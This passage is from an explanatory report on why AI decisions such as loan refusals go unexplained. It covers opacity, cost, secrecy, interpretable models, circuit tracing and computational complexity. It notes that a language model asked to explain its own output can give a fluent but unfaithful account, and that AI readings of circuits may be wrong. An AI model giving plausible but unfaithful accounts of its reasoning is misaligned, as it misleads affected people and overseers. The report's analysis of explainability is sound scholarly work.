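# Practical and Principled Limits on Explaining the Decisions of AI Systems

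## What it means to say that a system does not, or cannot, explain a decision

Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people or to advise the officials who make them. Many of these systems learn from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. For loans, a training procedure adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until its outputs fit the record of past loans, and the bank then applies the model to new customers. Such a model can predict well even if no one, including its makers, can explain why it gave a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for producing these explanations, and philosophers of science have argued about whether some computations are impossible for humans to understand.

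A decision may go unexplained because the explanation would cost too much to produce, give away a trade secret, or be too long for anyone to use. These are *practical limits*, which more money, time, access or skill would remove. Some researchers claim that there are also *principled limits*, which no amount of these would remove, given the system, the person who wants the explanation and the standard it has to meet. People say "cannot" in both cases, but the consequences differ. When the limit is practical, the dispute is about who should pay to remove it, but when it is principled, either the organization must use a different system or the person must accept an explanation that meets a lower standard.

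### One refusal, three systems

Suppose a bank rejects a loan applicant. She has missed two payments in the past year, and her debts come to 45 percent of her income. The bank might have used any of three systems to make this decision.

The simplest is a scorecard with ten factors, each worth 0 to 20 points. The bank lends to anyone who reaches 120. The applicant gets 4 points for her payment record, 6 for her debts and 102 for the other eight factors together, for a total of 112. A scorecard is an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow directly.

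The bank might instead use an ensemble of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, such as whether her debts are above 40 percent of her income, that ends in approval or refusal. The training procedure builds each tree from a different sample of past loans, and the ensemble outputs the majority result. Here, 312 of the 500 trees output a refusal.

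Or the bank might use a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text piece by piece. A clerk gives it the application form, three months of bank statements and a covering letter, and it returns the word "refuse".

An *explanation of a decision* is an account, for some person, of why the system produced this output from these inputs. It differs from a justification. The bank could justify the refusal by pointing out that people with heavy debts often default, without knowing why the ensemble produced it. It could also explain a scorecard perfectly but be unable to justify one of the ten factors.

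Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers one decision, such as why the bank refused this applicant. A *global* explanation covers the system's behaviour on all inputs, so that a reader could work out what would happen to any applicant. The scorecard's table of points gives both kinds of explanation on one page. A printout of all 500 trees in the ensemble is global and complete, but few people would learn anything from it.

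*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the decision. If the refusal letter cites the missed payments, but the ensemble would have refused the applicant even with a spotless record and approved her if she had worked in a different trade, the letter is plausible but unfaithful. This danger is greatest with *post-hoc* explanations, which someone obtains after the decision, either from a separate method or by asking the system for a further answer. If the clerk asks the language model why it returned "refuse", it will produce a fluent paragraph, but that paragraph is a second output, and showing that it matches whatever produced the first requires separate evidence.

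Two forms of explanation are common. A *feature attribution* gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. If an average applicant draws 150 votes for refusal from the ensemble, this applicant drew 162 more, and an attribution might assign 110 of those to the missed payments, 70 to the debts and minus 18 to a long time in the same job. A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. On the scorecard, a clean payment record would have earned the full 20 points and brought the applicant's total to 128. Paying down her debts until that factor earned 14 points would also have been enough, bringing her total to exactly 120.

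### Opaque to whom

A process is *opaque* to a person who does not know its relevant workings. Most of the debate about opacity starts from two definitions that the philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote for computer simulations, before the current wave of machine learning. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) responds to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who held that simulation raises few if any new philosophical problems. It argues that simulation removes humans from the centre of how knowledge is produced, because no person can follow part of the process that leads from theory to result.

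The "epistemically relevant elements" of a process are roughly the steps that someone would need to know to see why the result deserves belief. Under the first definition, a process is opaque to a knower X at a time t if X does not know all of these elements at t. Under the second, stronger definition, a process is *essentially* opaque to X if it is impossible, "given the nature of X", for X to know all of them.

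The definition of essential opacity drops the reference to time and concerns what X could ever know, not just what X happens to know. A trainee at the bank may find the scorecard opaque on Monday and clear by Friday. No amount of training would remove essential opacity, because it depends on X's nature, which for people includes how fast they read, how much they can hold in mind and how long they live. A process could therefore be essentially opaque to humans and clear to some other kind of mind. The definition also concerns knowing all the relevant steps, so a person may still be able to understand any single step. For example, a person can check one of the 500 trees in a minute.

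Humphreys applies this idea to most simulations, which he describes as so fast and complex that no human or group of humans can "in practice" reproduce or understand them. Later in the same paper he argues that philosophers of computational science should attend to what is possible in practice, and he dismisses as "a philosophical fantasy" the idea of a future computer that calculates every state in no time at all. He therefore means that the task is impossible for people with ordinary lifespans, though somebody with endless time might get through the steps. This limit is principled if a lifespan is part of the reader's nature, but not if it is a resource, since more time would then remove the obstacle. The first reading is closer to what Humphreys wrote, but it makes the limit depend on requiring a human being to know every relevant step, which is a very demanding standard and more than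 a loan applicant has much reason to ask for.

The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is central here, but Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that it has no clear meaning. A computation can be divided into steps in many ways. If the clerk treats the ensemble as a single step from application to verdict, she knows everything there is to know about it. If she treats it as 500 votes, she can easily read them all. Only if she divides it into thousands of comparisons between numbers does the list become too long to know, and by then it is doubtful that every item is relevant. The process is therefore not opaque when divided coarsely, and it may not be opaque even when divided finely, because the steps she doesn't know may not be relevant.

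Beisbart considers a repair by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, on which a process is opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. He thinks this solves the problem with the size of the steps but is still too narrow. The refused loan applicant, for example, wants to know why the votes fell as they did, not whether the bank's computer counted them correctly. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition fits decisions about people better, but because it requires only difficulty, not impossibility, it cannot by itself show that any limit is principled.

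### Three sources of opacity

Humphreys defined opacity but said little about its causes. For machine learning, the usual starting point on that question is *How the machine thinks* (Burrell 2016), which deals with systems that sort and rank people, such as those used for credit scoring and loan qualification. Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, where the information is available but the person looking at it cannot read code or statistics. The third arises from machine learning itself, from a mismatch between how the algorithms work and how people reason.

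All of them can apply to the same refusal. The bank may keep the scorecard's points secret so that customers cannot game them. It may give the ensemble's code to an applicant who has never seen a program. Even if the bank publishes everything and the applicant is a statistician, she still has to interpret 500 trees, built by a procedure that reduces errors on past loans but does not favour questions that match the reasons a loan officer would give. Neural networks, the type of model behind language models, are harder still to interpret because of their size.

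Specialists encounter this form of opacity even where nobody is hiding anything. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, who were considering deep learning to sort collision events. The detectors register some 600 million events a second, and the sorting keeps only about 100. With the new algorithms, the physicists could not reconstruct why one event was kept and another discarded. They had the code, the data and the training, but some of them still called the change a nightmare. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) applies Humphreys's idea to current language models. Schliesser writes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time, and that it is not obvious that they always could afterwards.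 He expressly leaves open whether this reflects physical reality or only somebody's weighing of costs and benefits, which a bank's customer would need to know.

In Humphreys's terms, secrecy and illiteracy both produce plain opacity: a person does not know the relevant elements now but could learn them if someone disclosed the documents or taught a course. Burrell's mismatch is the most likely candidate for a limit in principle, but whether it is one has to be settled by evidence rather than by definition. Engineers might be able to build a model whose internal computations resemble human reasoning, or find a way to translate an existing model's computations into terms people understand.

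### Is there a sharp line?

San Pedro (2024), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and less opaque to the same person after a year's study. On his account, even essential opacity comes in degrees, because knowers differ in their capacities. It differs from other opacity in that a given knower cannot reduce it below a certain level for a given process.

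His example is a swinging pendulum. Its angle θ obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where L is the length of the pendulum and g the acceleration due to gravity. San Pedro treats this as a problem for a computer, which works out the motion in many small numerical steps. For small swings, however, sin θ is nearly equal to θ. Put θ in its place and the equation has an exact solution that fits on one line,

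θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t),

with θ₀ as the starting angle. A student can follow every step of the derivation. Expert knowledge has turned an opaque process into a transparent one, and San Pedro concludes that simulations are not necessarily opaque after all.

An obvious objection is that the physicist has stopped simulating and started doing algebra. San Pedro answers that "simulation" can cover the whole activity of choosing, simplifying and solving a model. He also concedes that the expert knowledge may have absorbed the opacity, not removed it. The definition seems less important than the accuracy lost by replacing sin θ with θ. θ exceeds sin θ by about half a percent at a swing of 10 degrees and by 19 percent at 57 degrees, so the transparent formula is accurate only for small swings, while the original equation also covers large ones. An analyst at the bank could do the same with the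 ensemble by fitting a small scorecard to its decisions on people very like the applicant. The scorecard would be readable, but faithful to the ensemble only for such people.

Humphreys is closer to this position than the dispute suggests. In his 2009 paper, he accepts that if mathematicians found exact solutions to a model that now needs a computer, the link between the model and its application would no longer be opaque. He and San Pedro therefore both allow that replacing the process can remove the opacity. The distinction between practical and principled limits also still holds if opacity comes in degrees. On San Pedro's scale, a principled limit would be the minimum opacity that cannot be removed, and any opacity above that minimum would be practical, though it is hard to determine where the minimum lies.

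Newman (2016), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, disputes the cause, arguing that simulations become opaque because developers neglect good software engineering, not because of human limits. If so, much of what is called essential opacity results from engineering work that developers put off. This is plausible for a large program that many people have patched over the years. It applies less well to the ensemble, whose 500 trees would be just as hard to take in even if its code were immaculate.

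Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, agrees that the limitations of the knower are the wrong place to look, but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from those limitations nor responds to any change in them. This need not conflict with the idea that opacity is always relative to a person, because a process can be opaque to people without their limitations being the cause. In the loan case, if the bank has overwritten the version of the ensemble that ran on the day of the refusal and kept no copy, the applicant's question may have no recoverable answer, however clever the person who looks for it. This example does not establish the much bigger claim that machine learning produces such opacity even when all the records survive.

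### What would have to change?

Much of this disagreement arises because claims like "the bank cannot explain the decision" are not definitely true or false until four things are specified.

Whether a decision can be explained depends on the system and on who the explanation is for. The bank that cannot explain its ensemble's decision could have explained a scorecard's in a paragraph. A commenter on Schliesser's essay asked whether Humphreys opacity also applies to cars, refrigerators and televisions, since he did not know how any of them worked. Schliesser replied that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so the answer depends on circumstances. Among the refused applicant, the loan officer, the engineer and the regulator, an account that satisfies one may be useless to another.

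People most often leave out the standard of explanation. Creel distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, and knowledge of how the program actually ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Having one kind of knowledge doesn't guarantee having the others. If a clerk dropped a digit from the applicant's income, someone who fully understood the algorithm and the code still wouldn't learn of the error from them, but a record of the run would reveal it. Creel advises finding out which kind of transparency a task needs and supplying that, even where full transparency is impossible. She also rejects the idea that a person must be able to keep pace with the machine, since someone can examine a computation after it has finished. When a refusal letter goes out a week after the decision, there is time to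 do this.

The last detail to specify is how much money, time, access and skill the claim assumes. Once all the details are specified, a third party can check whether "cannot" is true. For example, someone might claim that no engineer at the bank could, within a month, tell this applicant which changes to her application would have reversed the ensemble's decision. That claim is probably false, because the engineer can rerun the ensemble with altered inputs thousands of times a day.

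None of the works cited above contains a single test for distinguishing practical limits from principled ones. The rest of this report uses its own test, which is to ask what would have to change for someone to give a missing explanation. There are five possible answers.

| What would have to change | In the loan case | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| The budget | The bank has not paid anyone to rerun the ensemble with altered inputs | Practical |
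| Permission | The firm that sold the scorecard forbids the bank to disclose the points | Practical |
| The reader | The applicant receives vote counts that she has no training to interpret | Practical if teaching or a better translation would do; principled if only a non-human mind could follow |
| The model | The applicant wants a one-page rule that is right about every customer, and no such page exists for the ensemble | Principled for the ensemble, but the bank could have used a scorecard |
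| Nothing that could change | She asks for the one factor whose correction would have won her the loan, when correcting either of two would have done so | Principled |

The table does not include lowering the standard, because that replaces the request instead of meeting it. Doing so may still be sensible, as in the last row, where the applicant would do well to ask for both factors.

The fourth row will cause the most trouble. The bank cannot remove an obstacle there by spending more on the ensemble, but the obstacle exists only because the bank chose the ensemble. The bank may therefore be right that it cannot explain this model but wrong that it could not have given an explanation. Answers can also move up the table as research advances. An obstacle that once required a different model may later require only an engineer's time, just as new mathematics could remove the opacity of one of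 Humphreys's simulations. But a claim that no change could remove an obstacle needs a proof, or at least an argument that does not depend on today's methods.

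## Cost, secrecy and the volume of information

Expense is the most ordinary obstacle to explaining a decision. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) observe that explanations "are not free", because producing them takes time and effort that people could spend on something else. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. The medical profession therefore requires new doctors to explain their decisions to senior ones, but doesn't require this of experienced doctors, who make fewer errors and whose time is worth more.

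### When society demands an explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, find that society obliges people to explain a decision when three conditions are met. The decision must affect someone other than the decision-maker. Knowing that it was wrong must have some value, such as compensation or a better decision next time. And there must be some reason to suspect an error, for example because the inputs were unreliable or forbidden, the result makes no sense, or the decision-maker had something to gain. The researchers treat these conditions as matters of degree, so a serious injury can justify an explanation even when suspicion is weak, as can strong suspicion when the harm is fairly minor.

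The refused loan applicant easily meets the first two conditions, since the refusal affects her and she could correct a mistake or apply again. The third is harder for her. She would have grounds for suspicion if she learned that the bank had never checked her credit record, or had lent to a neighbour with identical finances, but she could learn either only if she already knew something about how the bank decides. The condition fits US civil courts, where the person complaining must allege some mistake or wrongdoing before the other side has to answer. It fits automated decisions less well, because a bank could apply one faulty model to 50,000 people without giving any one of them a reason to be suspicious. In some US discrimination cases, including those about jobs and housing, statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude one group are enough to make the decision-maker explain.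 But a single applicant can't collect those statistics.

### What has to exist before anyone asks

Doshi-Velez and colleagues say an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. None of these requires following the system's computation, just as explaining a loan officer's decision doesn't require tracing signals through their neurons. They conclude that such explanations should generally be technically feasible for AI systems but may sometimes be "practically onerous".

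Most of the burden comes before the decision. For the bank to answer the applicant's questions later, it needs to have prepared several things:

- a list of the terms in which people will want explanations, such as "income" or "missed payment";
- examples labelled with those terms, from which the system can learn to translate raw inputs like bank statements into them;
- data on sensitive attributes such as race, reserved for testing, because a model without access to them can often reconstruct them from other data, such as shopping patterns;
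- the data from each decision, so that an engineer can reconstruct it and rerun it with changes;
- an explanation system, separate from the system that makes the decisions, and a way of checking that the two agree.

For each applicant, the explanation system produces a simple rule, such as "refused because of two missed payments and debts above 40 percent of income". An engineer then makes a thousand slightly altered copies of the application and runs both the rule and the ensemble on them. If they agree on 960 copies, the rule is 96 percent faithful for very similar applicants, and the engineer can list the 40 cases where it fails. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* points out that a regulator could therefore require a system to be explainable in some proportion of cases, allowing more complex logic in the few that need it.

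Human decision-makers don't need this much preparation. A loan officer who has kept no notes can still give her reasons a year later, although people are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons. An AI system keeps only what its designers chose to store, so a practical limit can become harder to overcome with time. Suppose an applicant comes to suspect that a bank's model penalizes older people, but the bank has never recorded anyone's age. No one can then tell from its data which inputs are proxies for age. The bank could have collected ages at little cost when it built the system. Later it may have to train a substitute measure or agree with the applicant on an acceptable one. If it has also deleted the application, it can't recover it, however much it spends.

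The cost per decision is also higher for small companies. Suppose that building and testing the explanation system takes 400 hours of work at $100 an hour, or $40,000. A national bank with 20,000 refusals a year would pay $2 per refusal in the first year, and a local lender with 200 refusals would pay $200. Doshi-Velez and colleagues worry about this effect on smaller companies and would not require every AI system to explain its decisions. For example, if a smart toaster had to explain why the bread was ready, a manufacturer might decide not to make it. For loans, they think society may reasonably accept the expense, and even a slightly less accurate system, to verify that the system does not discriminate. They concede that there was little data on what explanations cost, so "onerous" is their judgement.

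Their optimism about feasibility is most convincing for systems like the scorecard and the ensemble, whose inputs are named fields. An engineer can change the applicant's debts from 45 to 38 percent of income without changing anything else. The language model reads a covering letter, which has no such fields. Someone has to decide what counts as a factor, perhaps a mention of a divorce or an apologetic tone, and then rewrite the letter so that only that factor changes. The paper describes the same difficulty with images. To show that a security system doesn't discriminate by gender, a tester would need a second face that differed from the first only in gender.

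### Too much to read

If explanations are expensive, the bank could publish the model instead. This costs almost nothing, but the model may be too large for anyone to learn much from reading it. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) examines whether size is what makes neural networks hard to understand. Other writers have blamed four other properties. Neural networks compute with continuous quantities instead of discrete symbols. They are nonlinear, so doubling an input need not double its effect. They contain internal elements that nobody has assigned a meaning. They also learn from small batches of data, and the results depend on the order of the batches.

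Søgaard tests these properties by adding one to a model that people already find clear, such as a small decision tree, and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. He considers two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why it generally produces its outputs from its inputs. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, came from the training data.

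Most of these suspected causes of opacity do not by themselves make a system hard to understand. Decision trees are nonlinear, as are simple tax systems that apply a different rate above a threshold, and both can be easy to follow. Naive Bayes classifiers, which weigh the evidence from each input separately, compute with continuous probabilities and are easy to follow when small. An unnamed internal element may just be a combination of inputs, as mass combines volume and density. The order of the training data makes a model training-opaque, unless the procedure is certain to reach the same result in any order, but it does not affect how hard inference is to understand. Two networks with identical parameters are equally easy or hard to understand, even if one learned them from data and the other got them through an extremely unlikely random initialization.

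Size alone can make a model impossible to understand. No reader could follow a decision tree with a million nested questions, although each question is simple. Søgaard argues that a large naive Bayes classifier can be just as hard to explain. Its inputs contribute independently, so a patient person could go through a million parameters one at a time, but there is often no short list of those that matter. With a brief film review, a person can say that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, but as the reviews grow longer, the list of words soon exceeds what anyone can hold in mind.

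The result is convincing but limited. Søgaard admits that he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity, though he has found no small model that is opaque in this sense. His test also relies on judgements about what experts would find clear, not on experiments with readers. Finally, his definition specifies that the experts work "upon inspection", which excludes rerunning the ensemble with altered applications. Size is much less of an obstacle to an engineer who can do that.

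Large language models have too many parameters for a person to inspect one by one. Reading one parameter a second without sleeping, a person would need about 317 years to read ten billion, which is a small number for a current language model. Søgaard cites methods that remove 95% of a model's parameters with only a small loss of performance, but reading the remaining 500 million would still take nearly 16 years.

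A thousand people could divide up the original list and finish in less than four months, each reading ten million numbers, but none of them would know why the model refused the loan. They might not even know whether the bank had changed its model since last year, because the same network can be written as many different lists. According to Søgaard, the parameters of a layer with only ten of them can be arranged in more than 3.5 million equivalent ways. Complete disclosure of a large model therefore explains nothing to a person who has only the numbers.

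What she needs is a summary, and Søgaard describes the problem of making one as a trade-off. Suppose an analyst wants to approximate the original model with a smaller one. Over n cases, she looks for the small model that minimizes

Σ ℓ(yᵢᵃ, yᵢᵒ) + λ‖θᵃ‖₀

where yᵢᵒ is the original model's output in case i, yᵢᵃ is the small model's output, ℓ measures how far they disagree, and ‖θᵃ‖₀ is the number of nonzero parameters in the small model. The constant λ determines how heavily length counts against the summary.

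For example, suppose a 10-parameter summary of the ensemble disagrees with it about 80 applicants in a thousand, and a 40-parameter summary disagrees about 30. Each disagreement counts as 1. If λ is 1, the short summary scores 80 + 10 = 90 and the long one 30 + 40 = 70, so the long one is better. If λ is 2, the scores are 100 and 110, so the short one is better. The formula doesn't determine the right λ, which depends on the reader. An auditor with a week to study the summary would choose a lower value than an applicant who receives a one-page letter.

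### The labour of tracing one output

Summaries like these describe a model's behaviour from outside. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations, and it is very labour-intensive for language models. One of its main methods comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a group at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models.

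A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron transforms the information at each position. The perceptrons' individual elements are hard to label because each tends to respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore train a substitute for the perceptrons built from *features*, elements that often correspond to something a person can name. The training penalizes the substitute for failing to reproduce the perceptrons' outputs and for having many features active at once. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features.

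To explain one output, the researchers run the model on a prompt and correct the substitute's remaining errors, so that its outputs match the original's exactly. They then draw a graph of how the active features influenced each other and the output. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is

A = a × w,

where a is how active the first feature is and w is the weight of the connection between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software prunes the graph. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour that the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. A researcher works through these, groups similar features, and gives them labels. Because the substitute might reach the same output by a different route, the team also alters features inside the original model and checks whether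 the effects match the graph.

In one case, the model had to finish the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the prompt had supplied the N. The graph showed three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each passing through features for the first letter of its word and ending at "DAG". This explains the model's output, but completing an acronym is a much simpler task than deciding on a loan.

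Ameisen and colleagues report that, for a small 18-layer model, the uncorrected substitute predicts the same next piece of text as the original in about 50 percent of cases. They had removed the easy prompts from the test set. The figure is not the share of outputs that they can explain. Even successful graphs are incomplete, because the method holds attention fixed. In the loan case, a graph might show that a missed payment on the second bank statement contributed to "refuse", but not why the model attended to that line instead of the salary above it.

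Anthropic said that the method takes a few hours of human effort on prompts of only tens of words, and that even on short, simple prompts it captures only a fraction of the total computation. The loan file is far longer, perhaps 3,000 words across the form, statements and letter. If a 30-word prompt takes three hours and the effort grows in proportion to length, explaining the single word "refuse" would take 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks. The proportion is a guess, and the true figure could be much higher or lower, but no bank would spend anything like 300 hours on a refusal letter.

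Software has since automated part of the work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates the graphs for popular open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download, and a website for exploring them. Outside researchers no longer have to write the method from scratch, and although training a substitute is expensive, it can be reused many times. The slow part is understanding the graph, and for this Anthropic suggested only that AI assistance might help in future.

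The estimate of a few hours dates from 2025 and could fall quickly if AI systems learn to read the graphs reliably. Someone would then have to check those readings, since an account of a circuit can be fluent but wrong, just as a refusal letter can. The time needed is a practical limit, however large it is today, because better tools can reduce it. The bank may also lack access to the model's parameters. If it rents its language model from a company that does not release them, it cannot trace anything without that company's permission.

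### Secrecy

Companies often withhold explanations that they could give cheaply. A lender may fear that applicants will game its scorecard or that competitors will copy it. Neither motive depends on how complicated the model is.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* notes that governments often buy automated decision systems in secret or with little public oversight, and that freedom-of-information laws do not directly apply to the private companies that supply them. People affected by a system may therefore be unable to find out how it works, even if it is technically transparent.

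Trade secrets are also a weaker reason for withholding an explanation than they seem. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a system can be tested from outside without revealing its contents. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator can submit the same application with only the race changed and compare the results. This requires access to the system's answers but not to its parameters. A company with a very simple model has somewhat more reason to worry, because anyone who could submit unlimited variations to the scorecard would soon work out most of its points. But the bank could limit the number of tests or give the job to an auditor bound to confidentiality. How far the law accepts secrecy as a reason is a separate question.

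Describing machine-learning models as "inherently" opaque can make this kind of secrecy harder to challenge. If officials and customers believe that nobody can understand a model, a company that does not want to answer questions can claim that the technology prevents it from answering. The applicant cannot easily tell whether the company is unable to explain the decision or unwilling to.

Arguably, however, the opacity of machine learning puts outsiders in a better position than they would have with ordinary software. The people who write a large program by hand know its logic, which an outsider has to reconstruct from a huge amount of code. In a trained model, most of the complexity is in the learned parameters, which are as obscure to the engineers who trained it as to anyone else. The engineers' advantage is mostly in knowing how they collected and cleaned the data, which kind of model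 they chose, and which inputs they gave it. The code for this is comparatively short and relies heavily on standard libraries. Training also usually takes place on separate machines from those that run the finished model, so auditors could examine it without seeing all of a company's software, and they would be at no particular disadvantage if they had the same access as the engineers.

This argument works well against the claim that an audit would be pointless because nobody understands the model anyway. It is less convincing as a reason to think that an auditor and the bank's engineers would understand the model equally well. The engineers have watched the model fail in testing, tried and abandoned other versions, and learned which inputs cause trouble, while a visiting auditor starts without that experience. The data may also be the company's most valuable secret, in which case the company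 is no more willing to share it than it would be to share complex code. The argument depends on the condition "given equal access", and companies rarely grant such access unless someone makes them.

An audit of this kind might reveal something important, such as that the bank trained its model on loans from a period when it lent mostly to men, but it would not explain why the model refused this applicant. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that audits will not be reliable until people settle who conducts them, what they examine, why and how. If the bank chooses the auditor and decides what the auditor may see, it could obtain a certificate and still conceal as much as if it had refused to answer.

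### Choosing a model that people can read

Cost, volume and secrecy may be weaker reasons for not explaining a decision if the bank never needed a complicated model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case that such models are often unnecessary in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She disputes the common belief that a model has to be complicated to be accurate. She argues that complicated and simple models often differ little or not at all in accuracy when the inputs are well organized and meaningful, as in most records of loans or criminal convictions.

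One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is a trade secret. On data from Florida, three if-then rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. Rudin argues that such results can be expected more generally, because when many different models fit the same data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read.

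Machine learning can be useful even when a person can follow the resulting model, because reading a model is much easier than inventing it. Defenders of complicated models sometimes argue that if a person could follow a model's reasoning, a person could have programmed it by hand, which would make machine learning pointless. But a loan officer who can see at a glance that the scorecard adds up ten factors and gives up to 20 points for payment record could not have guessed which factors and point values best predict repayment. Training can find them and still produce a scorecard that fits on one page.

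Requiring explanations does sometimes reduce accuracy. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* warns that designers might reject a solution because it cannot be reduced to factors that people understand, even if it makes fewer errors overall. The paper suggests that in such cases it may be better to leave the decisions unexplained and monitor the system to check that its errors do not target protected groups. The case for large models is strong for language. Søgaard notes that high performance often requires many parameters, though he adds that much smaller models can often be trained to reproduce what a large one does. Rudin's three rules are evidence about tables of meaningful facts, and they do not show that any scorecard could handle text such as a covering letter.

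A bank can measure this by fitting a scorecard and an ensemble to the same past loans and testing both on loans not used in the fitting. Suppose the scorecard is right about 8,700 borrowers out of 10,000 and the ensemble about 8,760. If the 60 additional correct cases were all loans that would have defaulted at a cost of $5,000 each, the ensemble would save the bank $300,000, which the bank could compare with the cost of explaining the ensemble's decisions. If some were good customers whom the scorecard would have turned away, those applicants would benefit too. For the test to be fair, as much effort must go into the scorecard as into the ensemble. The scorecard must also stay short, because one with a thousand factors would run into Søgaard's problem of size.

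A bank that has never run this comparison has little basis for saying that it cannot explain its decisions, because it does not know what it would lose by using a simpler model. It also has little incentive to find out. A good simple model can take considerable skill and computing time to build, and it is mostly the applicants who benefit from being able to read it. Vendors have even less incentive, since it is hard to charge much for a model that a customer could copy onto one sheet of paper.

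## Explanations that exist but may take too long to compute

Even a bank that has kept its records, paid its engineers and disclosed its model may be unable to give an applicant the explanation she wants, because computing it would take too long. The explanation exists, and the bank could eventually find it by trying every possibility. But for several common kinds of model, computer scientists have proved that no method can find certain explanations quickly in every case, assuming the truth of a conjecture that most of them accept. This limit is practical, since more time would remove it, but it can look principled when the time needed exceeds the age of the universe.

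### The shortest reason for a refusal

Many of the proofs concern a *sufficient reason*, a set of inputs that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. High debts and a missed payment are a sufficient reason for a refusal if the bank refuses everyone who has both. The whole application is always a sufficient reason for its result, though not a helpful one. A *minimum* sufficient reason contains as few inputs as possible.

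Suppose a lender asks an applicant four yes-or-no questions. Are her debts above 40 percent of her income? Has she missed a payment in the past year? Has she been in her job for less than two years? Does she lack savings? The lender refuses anyone with high debts who has either a missed payment or both of the other two problems. This applicant answers yes to all four questions. A clerk looks for the shortest sufficient reason for her refusal by checking every set of her answers.

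| Answers held fixed | Sets to check | Sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None |
| One | 4 | None |
| Two | 6 | Debts and missed payment |
| Three | 4 | Debts, missed payment and job; debts, missed payment and savings; debts, job and savings |
| Four | 1 | All four |

To rule out "debts and job", the clerk needs only one counterexample, such as a person with high debts and a new job whom the lender approves because they have savings and have never missed a payment. To confirm "debts and missed payment", she has to try all four combinations of the other two answers. The lender refuses in each case, and this pair is the minimum sufficient reason.

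The clerk could have saved work by starting with all four answers and dropping any she didn't need. But if she had dropped the missed payment first, she would have been left with debts, job and savings. She could not have dropped any of those three, so she would have stopped at a reason longer than the shortest one. Finding a reason that cannot be shortened is often easier than finding the shortest possible reason.

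Each input is either in a set or out of it, so n inputs form 2^n sets. Four inputs form 16 sets, 20 form about a million, and 50 form about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that checked a million sets a second would need 36 years for 50 inputs and more than 36,000 years for 60. These times are underestimates, because checking a single set can mean trying every combination of the inputs left out of it.

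### What makes a problem hard

The slowness of trying every set does not rule out a faster method. The evidence against one comes from complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A method counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as n² or n³. The time needed to try every set doubles with each additional input, so it grows much faster than any fixed power.

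A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that someone can check efficiently. "Could this applicant reverse the refusal by changing at most three answers?" is in NP, because anyone who knows the right changes can rerun the model to check them. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so an efficient method for solving it would give efficient methods for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, remains unproven.

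*#P-hardness* (pronounced "sharp-P hardness") is the corresponding idea for counting problems, such as finding how many possible applicants with high debts the bank would approve. Counting them is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any, and often much harder.

Finding a minimum sufficient reason can be harder than any problem in NP. Even if someone hands the clerk the right two inputs for a neural network, she still has to check that no combination of values for the other inputs would overturn the decision, which may take too long. Such problems belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers generally believe extends beyond NP.

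### Which models make which questions hard

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) used these classes to test the common belief that some models are easier to interpret than others. It compared decision trees, linear models and neural networks on several questions about a single decision. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ensembles. In the table, "easy" means that an efficient method exists for every model of that kind.

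| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Ensemble of trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-hard | NP-hard |
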